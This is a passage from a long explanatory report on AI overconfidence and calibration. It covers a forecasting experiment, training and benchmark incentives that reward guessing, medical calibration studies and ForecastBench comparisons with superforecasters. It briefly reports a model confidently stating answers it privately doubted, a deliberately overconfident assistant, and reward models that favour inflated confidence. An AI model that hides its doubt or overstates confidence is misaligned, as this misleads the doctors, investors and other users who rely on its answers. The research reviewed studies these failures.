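| Migrants reaching Europe by sea | +20% | +471% | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Computing power of the Bitcoin network | −49% | +57% | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
| Commercial flights worldwide | −4% | +46% | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| New AI papers on a preprint site | −55% | +322% | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Roubles per US dollar | −15% | +70% | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

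People with either assistant did better than the control group, even though the careful assistant was off by 4% to 55% and the overconfident one by 13% to 471%. The average error was 0.89 in the control group, 0.68 with the careful assistant (24% lower) and 0.64 with the overconfident one (28% lower). The difference between the two assisted groups could be due to chance.

The Bitcoin question strongly affected this result. Some people seem to have confused the network's computing power with the price of a bitcoin, which is a far smaller number. The median forecast from users of the overconfident assistant was about 100,000 times higher than in the other groups, and much closer to the truth. Without that question, the careful assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%. The researchers had not planned this analysis, but their reason for leaving the question out is plausible.

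### Which errors the bad advice removed

On the flights question, the overconfident assistant's own answer was about twelve times as far off as the careful one's, but its users' average error was only a fifth that of the careful assistant's users. This is probably because people could type any number, and some had no idea of the right scale. An estimate that was 46% too high would still show them whether the answer was in the thousands or the millions. Schoenegger and colleagues report that most of the overconfident assistant's advantage came from its users making fewer forecasts so extreme that their errors had to be capped in the analysis.

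Medians support this explanation, because a few wild answers hardly affect them. The researchers took the median for each question, to represent the group as a whole, and averaged the results. Without the Bitcoin question, the two measures disagree about the overconfident assistant:

| Error on the other five questions | Control | Careful assistant | Overconfident assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using averages | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
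| Using medians | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

By the median measure, the overconfident assistant nearly doubled the error. It seems to have helped people who would otherwise have been very wrong, while making more typical forecasts worse. But including the Bitcoin question reverses the median result, with an error of 0.41 for people using the overconfident assistant and 0.55 for the control group. Six questions are therefore too few to settle the point, even with 991 participants, because everyone answered the same six.

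Professionals would probably gain less from this kind of help. A currency trader already knows the approximate rouble-dollar exchange rate, and on the question about that rate, the overconfident assistant's users did worse than the control group. The study found no difference between more and less skilled forecasters. This is weak evidence about experts, because the brief skill test included only three events to forecast and the people classed as skilled were not significantly more accurate on the main questions.

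The experiment also had no group working without AI. The researchers gave the control group a weak chatbot so that all participants would spend similar effort on the task. They acknowledge that AI could in principle make people less accurate than they would be without it, though they think this unlikely. The study therefore shows only that a strong model giving numbers helps more than a weak one that gives none. It doesn't separate the effect of the stronger model from the effect of receiving any number at all.

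Participants gave a single number for each question, so the study could not measure how confident they were. This is a serious gap in a test of overconfident advice. Suppose such advice improves a charity's estimate of migrant arrivals from 40% too low to 30% too low, but also leads the charity to believe the estimate is within 5%. If the charity then cancels its reserve of shelter beds, more people may go without shelter than under the original, less accurate estimate.

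The experiment was published in a journal in 2025 with the same main figures, but there seems to be no published replication. Spiro could not assign AI help at random in a study of the forecasting site Metaculus, and still listed an experiment comparing forecasters with and without AI as work to be done in 2026. GPT-4-Turbo is also three years old. A current model would probably help more if given the careful instructions, since models have become better forecasters, but if given the overconfident ones, its arguments for extreme numbers might be more persuasive and do more harm than the 2023 version's did.

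## The case that training produces overconfidence and can remove it

The overconfident assistant in that experiment was an ordinary model that researchers had told to sound sure. People who hold the third view think developers get a similar result by accident, because they train and test models in ways that reward unwarranted confidence. If they are right, different rewards should produce better-calibrated models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), written mainly by OpenAI researchers, makes this case most fully. It defines hallucinations as plausible falsehoods.

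### Learning from text

Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. They grade its predictions with the logarithmic score, which is best on average when the model's probabilities match the actual frequencies. If a word follows a phrase 60% of the time, training therefore pushes the model's probability for that word towards 60%.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that models at this stage, called base models, were well calibrated about the meaning of their answers as well as about single words. The finding held even for small models, and it covers answers given without step-by-step reasoning. As an exception to this pattern, *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) found poor calibration even in simple settings involving numbers.

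A model with well-calibrated next-word probabilities can still produce false statements in a confident tone. If a person's birthday is missing from the training text, such a model gives each date a probability of about 1 in 365. But when it completes the sentence "She was born on", it outputs one date, worded like any other fact, and the reader doesn't see the probability.

Kalai and colleagues prove a lower limit on such errors by comparing writing statements with sorting them. Any model can sort statements into true and false by checking whether the probability it gives each one is above a cutoff. A calibrated model writes falsehoods at a rate at least about twice its error rate when sorting an even mix of true and false statements. It can only guess when sorting birthdays it has never seen, so it is wrong half the time, and nearly every such birthday it writes will be wrong. The share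 of facts that appear exactly once in the training text is a good estimate of how much the model has never seen. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but its answers would then no longer match the text it was trained on, so later training has to teach it to give that answer.

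The training text also contains people's mistakes. Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which models repeated factual errors from it, and they note that later training reduces some of these, such as common misconceptions. Models could pick up reasoning biases in the same way. If people who write about medical tests often ignore how rare a disease is, a model that predicts their writing well will often ignore it too. This is plausible, but the paper's evidence covers only factual errors.

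### Learning from people's preferences

Developers next train the model to give answers that people like. In the usual method, raters compare pairs of answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers adjust the first model to earn higher predicted ratings. Unlike the logarithmic score, these ratings do not make an honest probability the best one to give.

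OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) provided the early evidence that this stage harms calibration. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4's probabilities closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning and matched it less closely afterwards. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of preference training from the effects of everything else OpenAI did at that stage.

*Trained on Tokens* comes closer to isolating the cause by comparing three versions of one small model, Mistral-7B. The base version and a version trained further on example answers were fairly well calibrated. A third version, which also learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, was significantly miscalibrated. The paper's explanation is that the first two kinds of training use a proper scoring rule and the third does not. The comparison covers only one family of models, but the result matches the theory's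 prediction.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that raters penalised expressions of doubt. Contrary to a common explanation for this overconfidence, they did not favour expressions of certainty, which were slightly more common in the answers they rejected (2.95%) than in those they chose (2.72%). A reward model showed the same pattern more strongly, scoring plain statements 4.03 on average, statements with added certainty 0.82 and statements with added doubt −1.86. A model trained on such scores learns mainly to omit expressions of doubt.

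Reward models can also reward answers for stating high numerical confidence. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) attached different confidence scores to identical answers, and the reward models consistently gave higher rewards to the versions with higher confidence scores, whether or not people had originally preferred the answer. This directly encourages overconfidence, since a model can earn a higher reward by claiming 90% confidence instead of 50%. Both studies are from 2024, and today's reward models may behave differently.

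### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues put most of the blame on how the field grades models. Ordinary grading gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so guessing never scores worse than admitting uncertainty, however unsure the model is. Even a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" checked ten influential tests and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has another model grade answers from 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest 5 or 6 for a fair answer with factual errors and 3 or 4 for one that doesn't help the user, so an honest "I don't know" may score lower than an answer with errors.

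*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the paper's revised version in *Nature*, shows the effect with two OpenAI models on 4,326 short factual questions.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, ordinary question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, ordinary question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
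| GPT-5-mini, told to guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On the ordinary questions, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini, although it gives more than three times as many wrong answers. When both models are told to guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate, which shows that its lower score on the ordinary questions came from declining to answer some of them.

These results show that the incentive exists, but not how much overconfidence it has caused. Developers choose among models and training methods partly by test scores, so some effect is likely. There is more direct evidence that preference training does harm, because researchers have compared models before and after it.

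### A penalty for wrong answers

The proposed remedy is to tell the model that it should answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, because a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A right answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right now loses 8 points on average.

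| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 10% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −8 | −1 | 0.5 |

This applies the decision threshold from medicine to answering questions, with a benefit of 1 for a right answer and a harm of t/(1 − t) for a wrong one.

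Exams have long used penalties like this. Kalai and colleagues want two further changes. First, the question should state the penalty, so that a model can guess only when guessing is harmless. Otherwise, whether a cautious or a bold model scores higher depends on a rule that neither was told. Second, the main tests that developers compete on should include penalties, because a few separate hallucination tests cannot outweigh hundreds that reward guessing.

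A single threshold reveals only whether the model's confidence is above or below it. Using many thresholds reveals much more. The 2026 paper has an equivalent version of the rule in which a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns t and a wrong answer earns 0. If a model keeps the same answer throughout and gives it whenever its confidence exceeds t, its average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 works out as

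½ × (1 + accuracy − Brier score)

The rule therefore rewards correct answers as well as accurate confidence. Using the Brier score alone would give full marks to a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence.

The 2026 paper also tested whether stated penalties would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard, in which a model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard lowered the accuracy of all four leading models tested, with GPT-5 falling from 49% to 42%. With a stated penalty of 1 point, it raised all four scores, and GPT-5's average rose from 0.18 to 0.30. A different version of the safeguard, which picked the better of two answers instead of abstaining, helped when the stated penalty was zero.

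At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, even though the instructions stated the rule. Each would have done better by declining every question. Telling a model the stakes is therefore not enough if it overestimates its chance of being right.

### How far developers and test-makers have adopted it

Only some tests have adopted scoring that discourages guessing. In November 2025 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis introduced a factual test that subtracts wrong answers from right ones and does not penalise abstaining. Its paper, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), cites Kalai and colleagues on why tests should change. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) reports that only three of the first 36 models scored above zero.

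Scores have since risen a lot. In the current edition of Artificial Analysis' benchmark, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67 and gets 79% of questions right. This implies that it gets about 12% wrong and declines about 9%, so when it doesn't give the right answer, it still gives a wrong one more often than it declines. With a penalty of 9 points for each wrong answer, the same answers would score about −29. The model might decline more often if told of this penalty, but a penalty of 1 is clearly too lenient to show whether a model is safe for decisions where errors are very harmful.

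Artificial Analysis' overall ranking of models gives abstention little weight. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, factual accuracy makes up 10% of the index and avoiding hallucination 5%. Four other tests, which together make up 45%, are scored only on whether the model passes. A separate legal test, however, gives no credit for work that contains any material hallucination.

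Anthropic reports a net accuracy score of this kind. On factual questions, its Mythos 5.1 model abstains less often than Mythos 5. It gives more right answers, which would look like an improvement if only accuracy were measured, but it also gives more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower.

Some researchers have set higher penalties for wrong answers. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests products that answer questions from a collection of documents. It deducts 4 points for each wrong answer, so answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above 80%. It does not tell the products about the penalty, because it aims to measure how they behave as sold.

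A scoring rule can give credit for abstaining and still reward overconfidence. *VB* (2026), a test of reasoning about images, gives 0.25 points for abstaining and nothing for a wrong answer, while a right answer earns the model's stated confidence as its score. A model that is 60% sure expects 0.36 points if it reports 60% confidence and 0.60 if it claims to be certain. The rule discourages wild guesses, but whenever the model does answer, it scores best by claiming certainty.

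Researchers have also begun to include the penalty in the training reward, but this may not work even if the incentive is correct. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that earlier attempts had trouble teaching a single model to follow whatever threshold the user states.

### Objections

Some uncertainty will remain however developers train a model. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's summary of the research, accepts this but notes that a model can always abstain. Abstaining works for a factual question such as someone's birthday, but less well for a forecast or a diagnosis, where nobody knows the answer yet and someone still has to decide. An investor can use a well-founded estimate that bonds have a 60% chance of rising, but a model that answers only when it is at least 90% confident would withhold it. For these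 questions it is better to have the model state a probability and to grade that probability with a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score.

A calibrated model can also be wrong often. If its confidence is 80% on every question and the threshold is 75%, it should answer all of them, and it will get one in five wrong. If the threshold were 90%, it should answer none. The model lacks discrimination, the ability to assign higher confidence to its correct answers than to its wrong ones, and the penalty cannot guarantee that. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that the rule provides an incentive but does not ensure that the model can estimate its chance of success accurately. *DiCal* (2026), which proposes a way to correct confidence, warns that better calibration may make users trust answers that are still incorrect.

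Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold, and that the right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the use. This is less of a problem for a hospital or a bank than for a public chatbot, because an institution can work out its own threshold and put it in the software's standing instructions.

Commercial pressure may be harder to overcome. OpenAI says that accuracy scoreboards motivate developers to build models that guess. Better scoreboards would remove that motive, but customers may well share the raters' dislike of expressed doubt, and a company whose model often says "I don't know" could lose them to one whose model always answers. Developers can resist this pressure, as OpenAI did when it released GPT-5-mini even though it scored below o4-mini on accuracy in the factual test. A developer willing to accept a lower score could train for calibration now, without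 waiting for the tests to change.

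## Whether current models know when they are likely to be wrong

Michael and colleagues ran the broadest test of how well models judge their own answers. They studied eleven models from 2024 and 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and found that average confidence was 88% while average accuracy was 79%. They committed to their main analyses in advance by preregistering the study, which left less room to pick out flattering results.

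The nine-point gap is an average over very different results. The table shows four of the six question sets, with each model weighted equally.

| Question set | Average accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 96% | 91% |
| Reading comprehension | 94% | 82% |
| True-or-false trivia | 82% | 92% |
| Logic puzzles | 59% | 84% |

The models were underconfident on the two easier sets and overconfident on the two harder ones. Psychologists found the same pattern in people in the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect.

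Which questions are hard depends on the model. On the logic puzzles, which come from the entrance exam for American law schools, four models got more than 95% right and stated 94% confidence on average. The other seven averaged 37% right and 78% confidence. Their accuracy was 59 points lower than the first four's, but their confidence was only 16 points lower. This comparison uses just 86 puzzles, because the researchers kept only questions that all eleven models had answered in a usable form.

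In another set, the researchers gave the models answers to rate, about half of them false, and told each model that the answers were its own. Claude Sonnet 4 stated 96% confidence on average, although only 52% of the answers were true. The average confidence for o3 was 54%.

### A test with known probabilities

A list of right answers cannot show how confident a model should have been on any single question. The researchers therefore built a test called LifeEval, in which the true probability is known. The model learns a person's sex and an age that the person has reached, such as an American man who has lived to at least 25. It guesses his age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. For a guess g and a margin r, US government life tables give the true probability:

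probability = Σ (chance of surviving to age i) × (chance of dying at age i), for i from g − r to g + r

A narrower margin makes the question harder without changing its subject. With a margin of one year, the models stated 34.2% confidence on average and had a 9.6% chance of being right. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5% confidence on average and had a 92.0% chance of being right.

The best possible guess for each question would be right 56.8% of the time on average, and both kinds of model came close to that. They differed much more in confidence, where reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did far better than those the study classes as chat models.

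| | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Average confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation of confidence with true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Rise in overconfidence per point of difficulty | 0.17 | 0.73 |

In the last row, difficulty is 100% minus the best achievable chance of being right. A model would score about 0 if it lowered its confidence by one point for each extra point of difficulty, and about 1 if it always stated the same confidence. Claude Haiku 3, an older chat model, scored 0.996.

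Some reasoning models may have memorised the life tables during training. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 to search the models' written reasoning for specific table values. It found strong evidence of them in about 71% of answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 and in half of those from o3, but almost none in answers from the two Claude reasoning models, one of which was Claude Sonnet 4 itself. Those two still scored 0.18 and 0.33 on the last measure in the table, well below five of the six chat models, so memorisation probably does not explain the whole advantage. But many of the reasoning models were also larger or newer than the chat models, and the study cannot separate the effect of reasoning from the effects of being larger or newer.

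### How noise alone can produce the hard-easy effect

Suppose half of a model's questions are easy, with a 90% chance of a right answer, and half are hard, with a 50% chance. The model can tell which kind it has been given, but only three times out of four. When a question seems easy, its real chance of being right is

0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80%

By the same reasoning, the chance is 60% when a question seems hard. If the model states exactly these figures, it is perfectly calibrated.

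Among the same answers, the model's stated confidence on the hard questions is 60% three times out of four and 80% otherwise. This averages 65%, but its accuracy is 50%. On the easy questions, its stated confidence averages 75% and its accuracy is 90%. A perfectly calibrated model therefore shows the hard-easy effect, because its confidence does not fully separate hard questions from easy ones.

Michael and colleagues favour noise as the explanation but do not think it accounts for everything. In the example, the model's average overconfidence across all questions is zero, whereas the chat models on LifeEval averaged 14 points. LifeEval questions also state the margin, so a model that gives a 34% chance of guessing someone's age at death to within a year has the information it needs to recognise that the task is hard.

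In this example, the model is perfectly calibrated over all cases, but it will be overconfident by 15 points if a doctor asks it only about difficult ones.

### Confidence in medical answers

Older models' confidence hardly helped to identify wrong medical answers. Omar (2025), in *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, gave twelve models 655 exam questions, each worded three ways. The models' confidence averaged 76.1% on right answers and 74.4% on wrong ones. For GPT-4o, one of the two most accurate models, the averages were 64% and 59%. Given the spread of its scores, that gap corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 0.6, where 0.5 is chance.

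GPT-4o was underconfident in this test, with average confidence below its accuracy of about 74%. Correcting that average would not make its confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

More recent models do better. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) compares GPT-4.1-nano, a small model from 2025, with GPT-5.5 on 1,373 medical questions. The last row of the table shows the Brier score each model would have had if its stated confidence in every answer had equalled its overall accuracy.

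| | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.4% | 84.9% |
| Average confidence | 79.7% | 91.2% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.276 | 0.062 |
| AUROC | 0.582 | 0.819 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.318 | 0.112 |
| Brier score with constant confidence | 0.246 | 0.128 |

GPT-4.1-nano's confidence figures were worse than using the same figure for every answer. GPT-5.5's were only about an eighth better than that baseline, and its average confidence in its wrong answers was still high. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from size and how much from newer training.

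A model's average calibration error can also hide large differences between medical specialties. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 100 questions from each of 20 specialties. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 had the lowest calibration errors, at 0.060 and 0.063. Gemini 2.5 was second in accuracy but fifth in calibration, with an error of 0.094. Across the six models, the average error ranged from 0.041 for questions about skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine.

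The hard-easy effect may again explain part of that range, because the models were most accurate on skin and least accurate on social and preventive medicine. Small samples also inflate the errors. A perfectly calibrated model that stated 90% confidence in every answer would show an average error of about 0.024 on 100 questions by chance.

### Questions with the right answer removed

Exam questions normally include the right answer among the options, but a doctor may ask an AI a question that the available facts can't answer. Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning*, found that models had trouble recognising questions they could not answer. The GPT-5.5 figures above come from the same set of questions and suggest that models have become better at this but are still unreliable. GPT-5.5 recognised 67.8% of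 the cases in which the right answer was missing, compared with 19.1% for GPT-4.1-nano. For questions with no knowable answer, the figures were 56.2% and 25.9%.

In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 500 medical exam questions, replacing the right answer with the option "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". The results for two of the models show that abstention and confidence need to be measured separately.

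| | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original questions | 78.4% | 82.8% |
| Confidence on the original questions | 90.9% | 80.9% |
| Confidence with the right answer removed | 86.3% | 69.1% |
| Chose "insufficient information" | 38.2% | 19.2% |
| Chose a wrong option with confidence above 80% | 42.8% | 18.6% |

GPT-5 abstained half as often as GPT-4o, so it gave more wrong answers. But only 23% of its wrong answers came with confidence above 80%, compared with 69% of GPT-4o's. GPT-5 would be safer for a doctor who rechecks every answer below 80% confidence, because fewer of its errors would go unchecked.

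The low abstention rates may partly reflect the wording of the new option, "insufficient information". Removing the right answer removes no facts about the patient, so that option is not quite true. A doctor who knew the answer would look for "none of these". *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) avoids this problem with two tests. When the right answer is missing, the model can choose "None of the other answers is correct", and when facts about the patient are missing, it can choose "There is not enough information to answer this question".

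Tahermazandarani and colleagues also tried adding warnings to the original questions, such as a note that some clinical details might be incomplete. GPT-4o's average confidence fell only from 90.9% to 89.5% under the strongest warning. The questions still contained all their details and GPT-4o's accuracy did not fall, so there was little reason for its confidence to fall, though the researchers regard the small drop as a failure to respond to uncertainty. Deleting details that the answer depends on is a better test. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) does this both with and without an option to abstain, so it can show whether confidence falls even when the model has to answer.

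### Scans, skin photographs and stepwise diagnosis

In *Confident but Unreliable* (2026), models reading single slices from brain MRI scans almost never declined to answer, even though none could reliably say which side of the brain a lesion was on. They scored between 0.23 and 0.35 on that question, where guessing would give 0.25. Most could tell a brain from something else. Gemma-4-12B, a small open model from Google, was the most accurate overall but also the most confident when it was wrong.

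*Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) asked three models to list possible diagnoses for 318 cases and rate their confidence in each on a five-point scale. Across all the listed diagnoses, higher ratings went with more agreement from a panel of dermatologists. But the average rating for a model's first choice was 4.1 to 4.2, and it hardly changed between cases the panel found easy and those it found difficult. The ratings could therefore help a doctor compare the diagnoses listed for one patient, but not decide which patients' results to check. Agreement with a panel is an imperfect standard, since dermatologists can agree on a wrong diagnosis.

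*DDX-TRACE* (2026) tests diagnosis as a process, in which a model has to gather evidence before it lists up to four possible diagnoses with a probability for each. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored best on how they distributed their confidence, at 0.531 and 0.504. Several models adapted for medicine or radiology had negative scores because they gave too much probability to clinically unacceptable diagnoses. Medical training evidently does not guarantee that a model will assess its own answers better. In the brain MRI tests, the medical model was also the worst at distinguishing a brain from something else.

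### The newest models

Most of these models are from 2025 or earlier, and the leading models have become much more accurate since. There seem to be no published figures comparing stated confidence with accuracy for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. Developers and independent testers have instead measured how often recent models decline to answer and how often they state something false.

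On the factual test by Artificial Analysis, the Argon and Carbon versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest "hallucination rate", at 4%. This rate covers only the questions a model did not get right, and is the share of them that it answered wrongly instead of declining or answering in part. Claude Fable 5.2 is the most accurate model on the test, but its scores imply a hallucination rate of about 57%. Gemini 4 is less accurate. Its net score is outside the top three, which, given its 4% hallucination rate, means it gets at most about 66% of the questions right.

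Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If Gemini 4 Argon gets 60% of questions right, for example, it gets less than 2% wrong. With a penalty of 9 points per wrong answer, it would score about 46, and the same Claude Fable 5.2 answers would score about −29.

However, a low rate doesn't show that a model can identify which questions it should decline. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, ranks third on this measure at 8%. Gemini 4 may be good at recognising which questions it would get wrong, or it may just decline often. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to know how many of the declined questions it would have answered correctly.

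The developers' own reports also don't compare models' confidence with their accuracy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does report two encouraging results. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations that users had flagged as containing mistakes. In a test where the models needed a search tool that was unavailable, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention this ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

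Anthropic reported "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. If that interpretation is right, the model had some signal of its own doubt but did not express it. Better training could in principle teach such a model to express its doubt, whereas a model without that signal would first have to acquire one.

### What measurement would settle the question

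In the missing test, researchers would set up the newest models as a hospital would use them and give them new cases that cannot have appeared in their training. Each model would output a diagnosis and the probability that it was correct before anyone knew the outcome, and doctors would later establish the correct diagnosis by biopsy, surgery or follow-up. The cases would need to be ones on which doctors would consult an AI in practice. If the test had a larger share of easy cases than the hospital does, the models would look less overconfident than they would be in use.

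Each case would also come in a second version with an important detail removed and an option to say that information is missing. Researchers could then measure whether a model's confidence falls with its accuracy in medicine, as LifeEval does for lifespans. If removing the detail lowers a model's accuracy by 30 points, its confidence should fall by about 30 points too.

The test would have to be large. Suppose a hospital will leave high-confidence answers unchecked only if fewer than 5% of them are wrong, and the true figure is 3%. Researchers would need about 630 such answers to have an 80% chance of showing, at the usual 5% significance level, that the error rate is below the limit. Testing 20 specialties separately would take about 12,600 high-confidence answers from each model, whereas Boie and colleagues had 2,000 answers, whatever their confidence. A hospital could start with the few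 specialties where it most wants to rely on the AI, and keep checking every answer in the others.

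## Whether more capable forecasting models are also better calibrated

Forecasts are easier to check than diagnoses because the outcome usually becomes public. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is the main test comparing AI forecasters with superforecasters. On its yes-or-no questions, the best AI systems now do about as well as superforecasters. But when researchers asked models to forecast ranges for quantities that grow quickly and may suddenly fall, more capable models sometimes scored worse.

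### How ForecastBench works

*How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, describes ForecastBench, which poses 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half are "dataset questions", which software writes from public data, such as whether the Philippines will have more riots than its recent average. The other half are "market questions" from betting and forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus. One was whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties by a certain date.

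Raw Brier scores cannot fairly compare forecasters who answered different questions, because some questions are easier. The researchers therefore subtract an estimate of each question's difficulty. For a market question, the estimate is the squared error of the market's own price m on the day forecasts are due:

adjusted score = (p − y)² − (m − y)²

If the market price implies a 70% chance of an event, a forecaster gives it 80% and it happens, the forecaster's score is their squared error minus the market's, or 0.04 − 0.09 = −0.05. A negative score means the forecaster did better than the market. Dataset questions have no market price, so the researchers fit a statistical model in which each score is the sum of the forecaster's skill and the question's difficulty. They add the average difficulty back before publishing the scores, so the results look like ordinary Brier scores.

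### The July 2026 result

In October 2025, superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best language model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 (lower is better). Nine months later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The highest-ranked system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several language models. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one observed about 41% of the time. For entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14% to 16%.

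The institute says that many of the error ranges overlap substantially, and that the results fit parity better than an AI lead. Failing to find a difference does not prove there is none, though, especially when the error ranges are wide. The human forecasts date from 2024, and the newest systems have not answered the same questions. The comparison therefore depends on the adjustment for question difficulty, which the institute says becomes less reliable over time.

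Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, thinks the comparison understates what people can do. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and revise as news arrives. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that AI developers now know what types of dataset question to prepare for, which the superforecasters did not. These are good reasons to doubt that AI has matched a superforecasting team. But few organisations have such a team, so for most, a lone superforecaster is already a demanding standard.

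The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December. In a more recent comparison by Metaculus, ten of its professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be chance (p = 0.935; Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

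### Copying the market price

Good Judgment also objects that AI systems may copy market prices. On the main leaderboard, forecasters see each market question's price as it stood about ten days before forecasts are due, so a model can score well by copying that price without doing any forecasting. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with these prices, and 26 of its 122 forecasts matched them exactly.

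In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated the score a forecaster would get by copying. The table uses ForecastBench's index, on which always forecasting 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100.

| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| The institute's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price exactly | 70.9 |
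| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The institute's test models were barely better than a constant forecast of 50% when they weren't given the price. Giving them the price improved their forecasts greatly, but copying it exactly would have been better still. These models had no web search, so an AI system can do better without a price than the first row shows.

Cassi scored almost six points higher than a forecaster that only copied the prices, so copying alone cannot explain its score. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and one wrote that a price of 36% was "about right", so comparing them with Cassi is fair in that respect.

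It is less certain that Cassi's system or the superforecasters beat the market. Dominus compared 527 entries with the market price on the due date and found 442 significantly worse. None was significantly better after a correction for multiple tests. Tested separately, Cassi's system and the superforecasters both beat the market (p = 0.004 and 0.017). Dominus defends the separate tests by noting that others had already singled out both. That defence is weaker for Cassi's system, because the institute had singled it out for its high score on much the same data.

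Cassi openly uses market prices. In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds describe an earlier version that compared its forecast with the market price and reconsidered when the two differed widely. This improved its Brier score by nearly 0.01. Using all the available evidence is good forecasting, but the resulting score is little evidence of how well Cassi forecasts questions that have no market.

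A company forecasting whether a supplier will fail has no market price to consult. The closest evidence comes from the dataset questions, which also lack market prices and on which AI systems matched superforecasters in May 2026. But those questions come with long public records, which the company may not have for its supplier.

Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did no better than the market. According to its written reasoning for one decision, the system had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". An investor who can already see the market price would gain little from such a system.

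### What the better scores reflect

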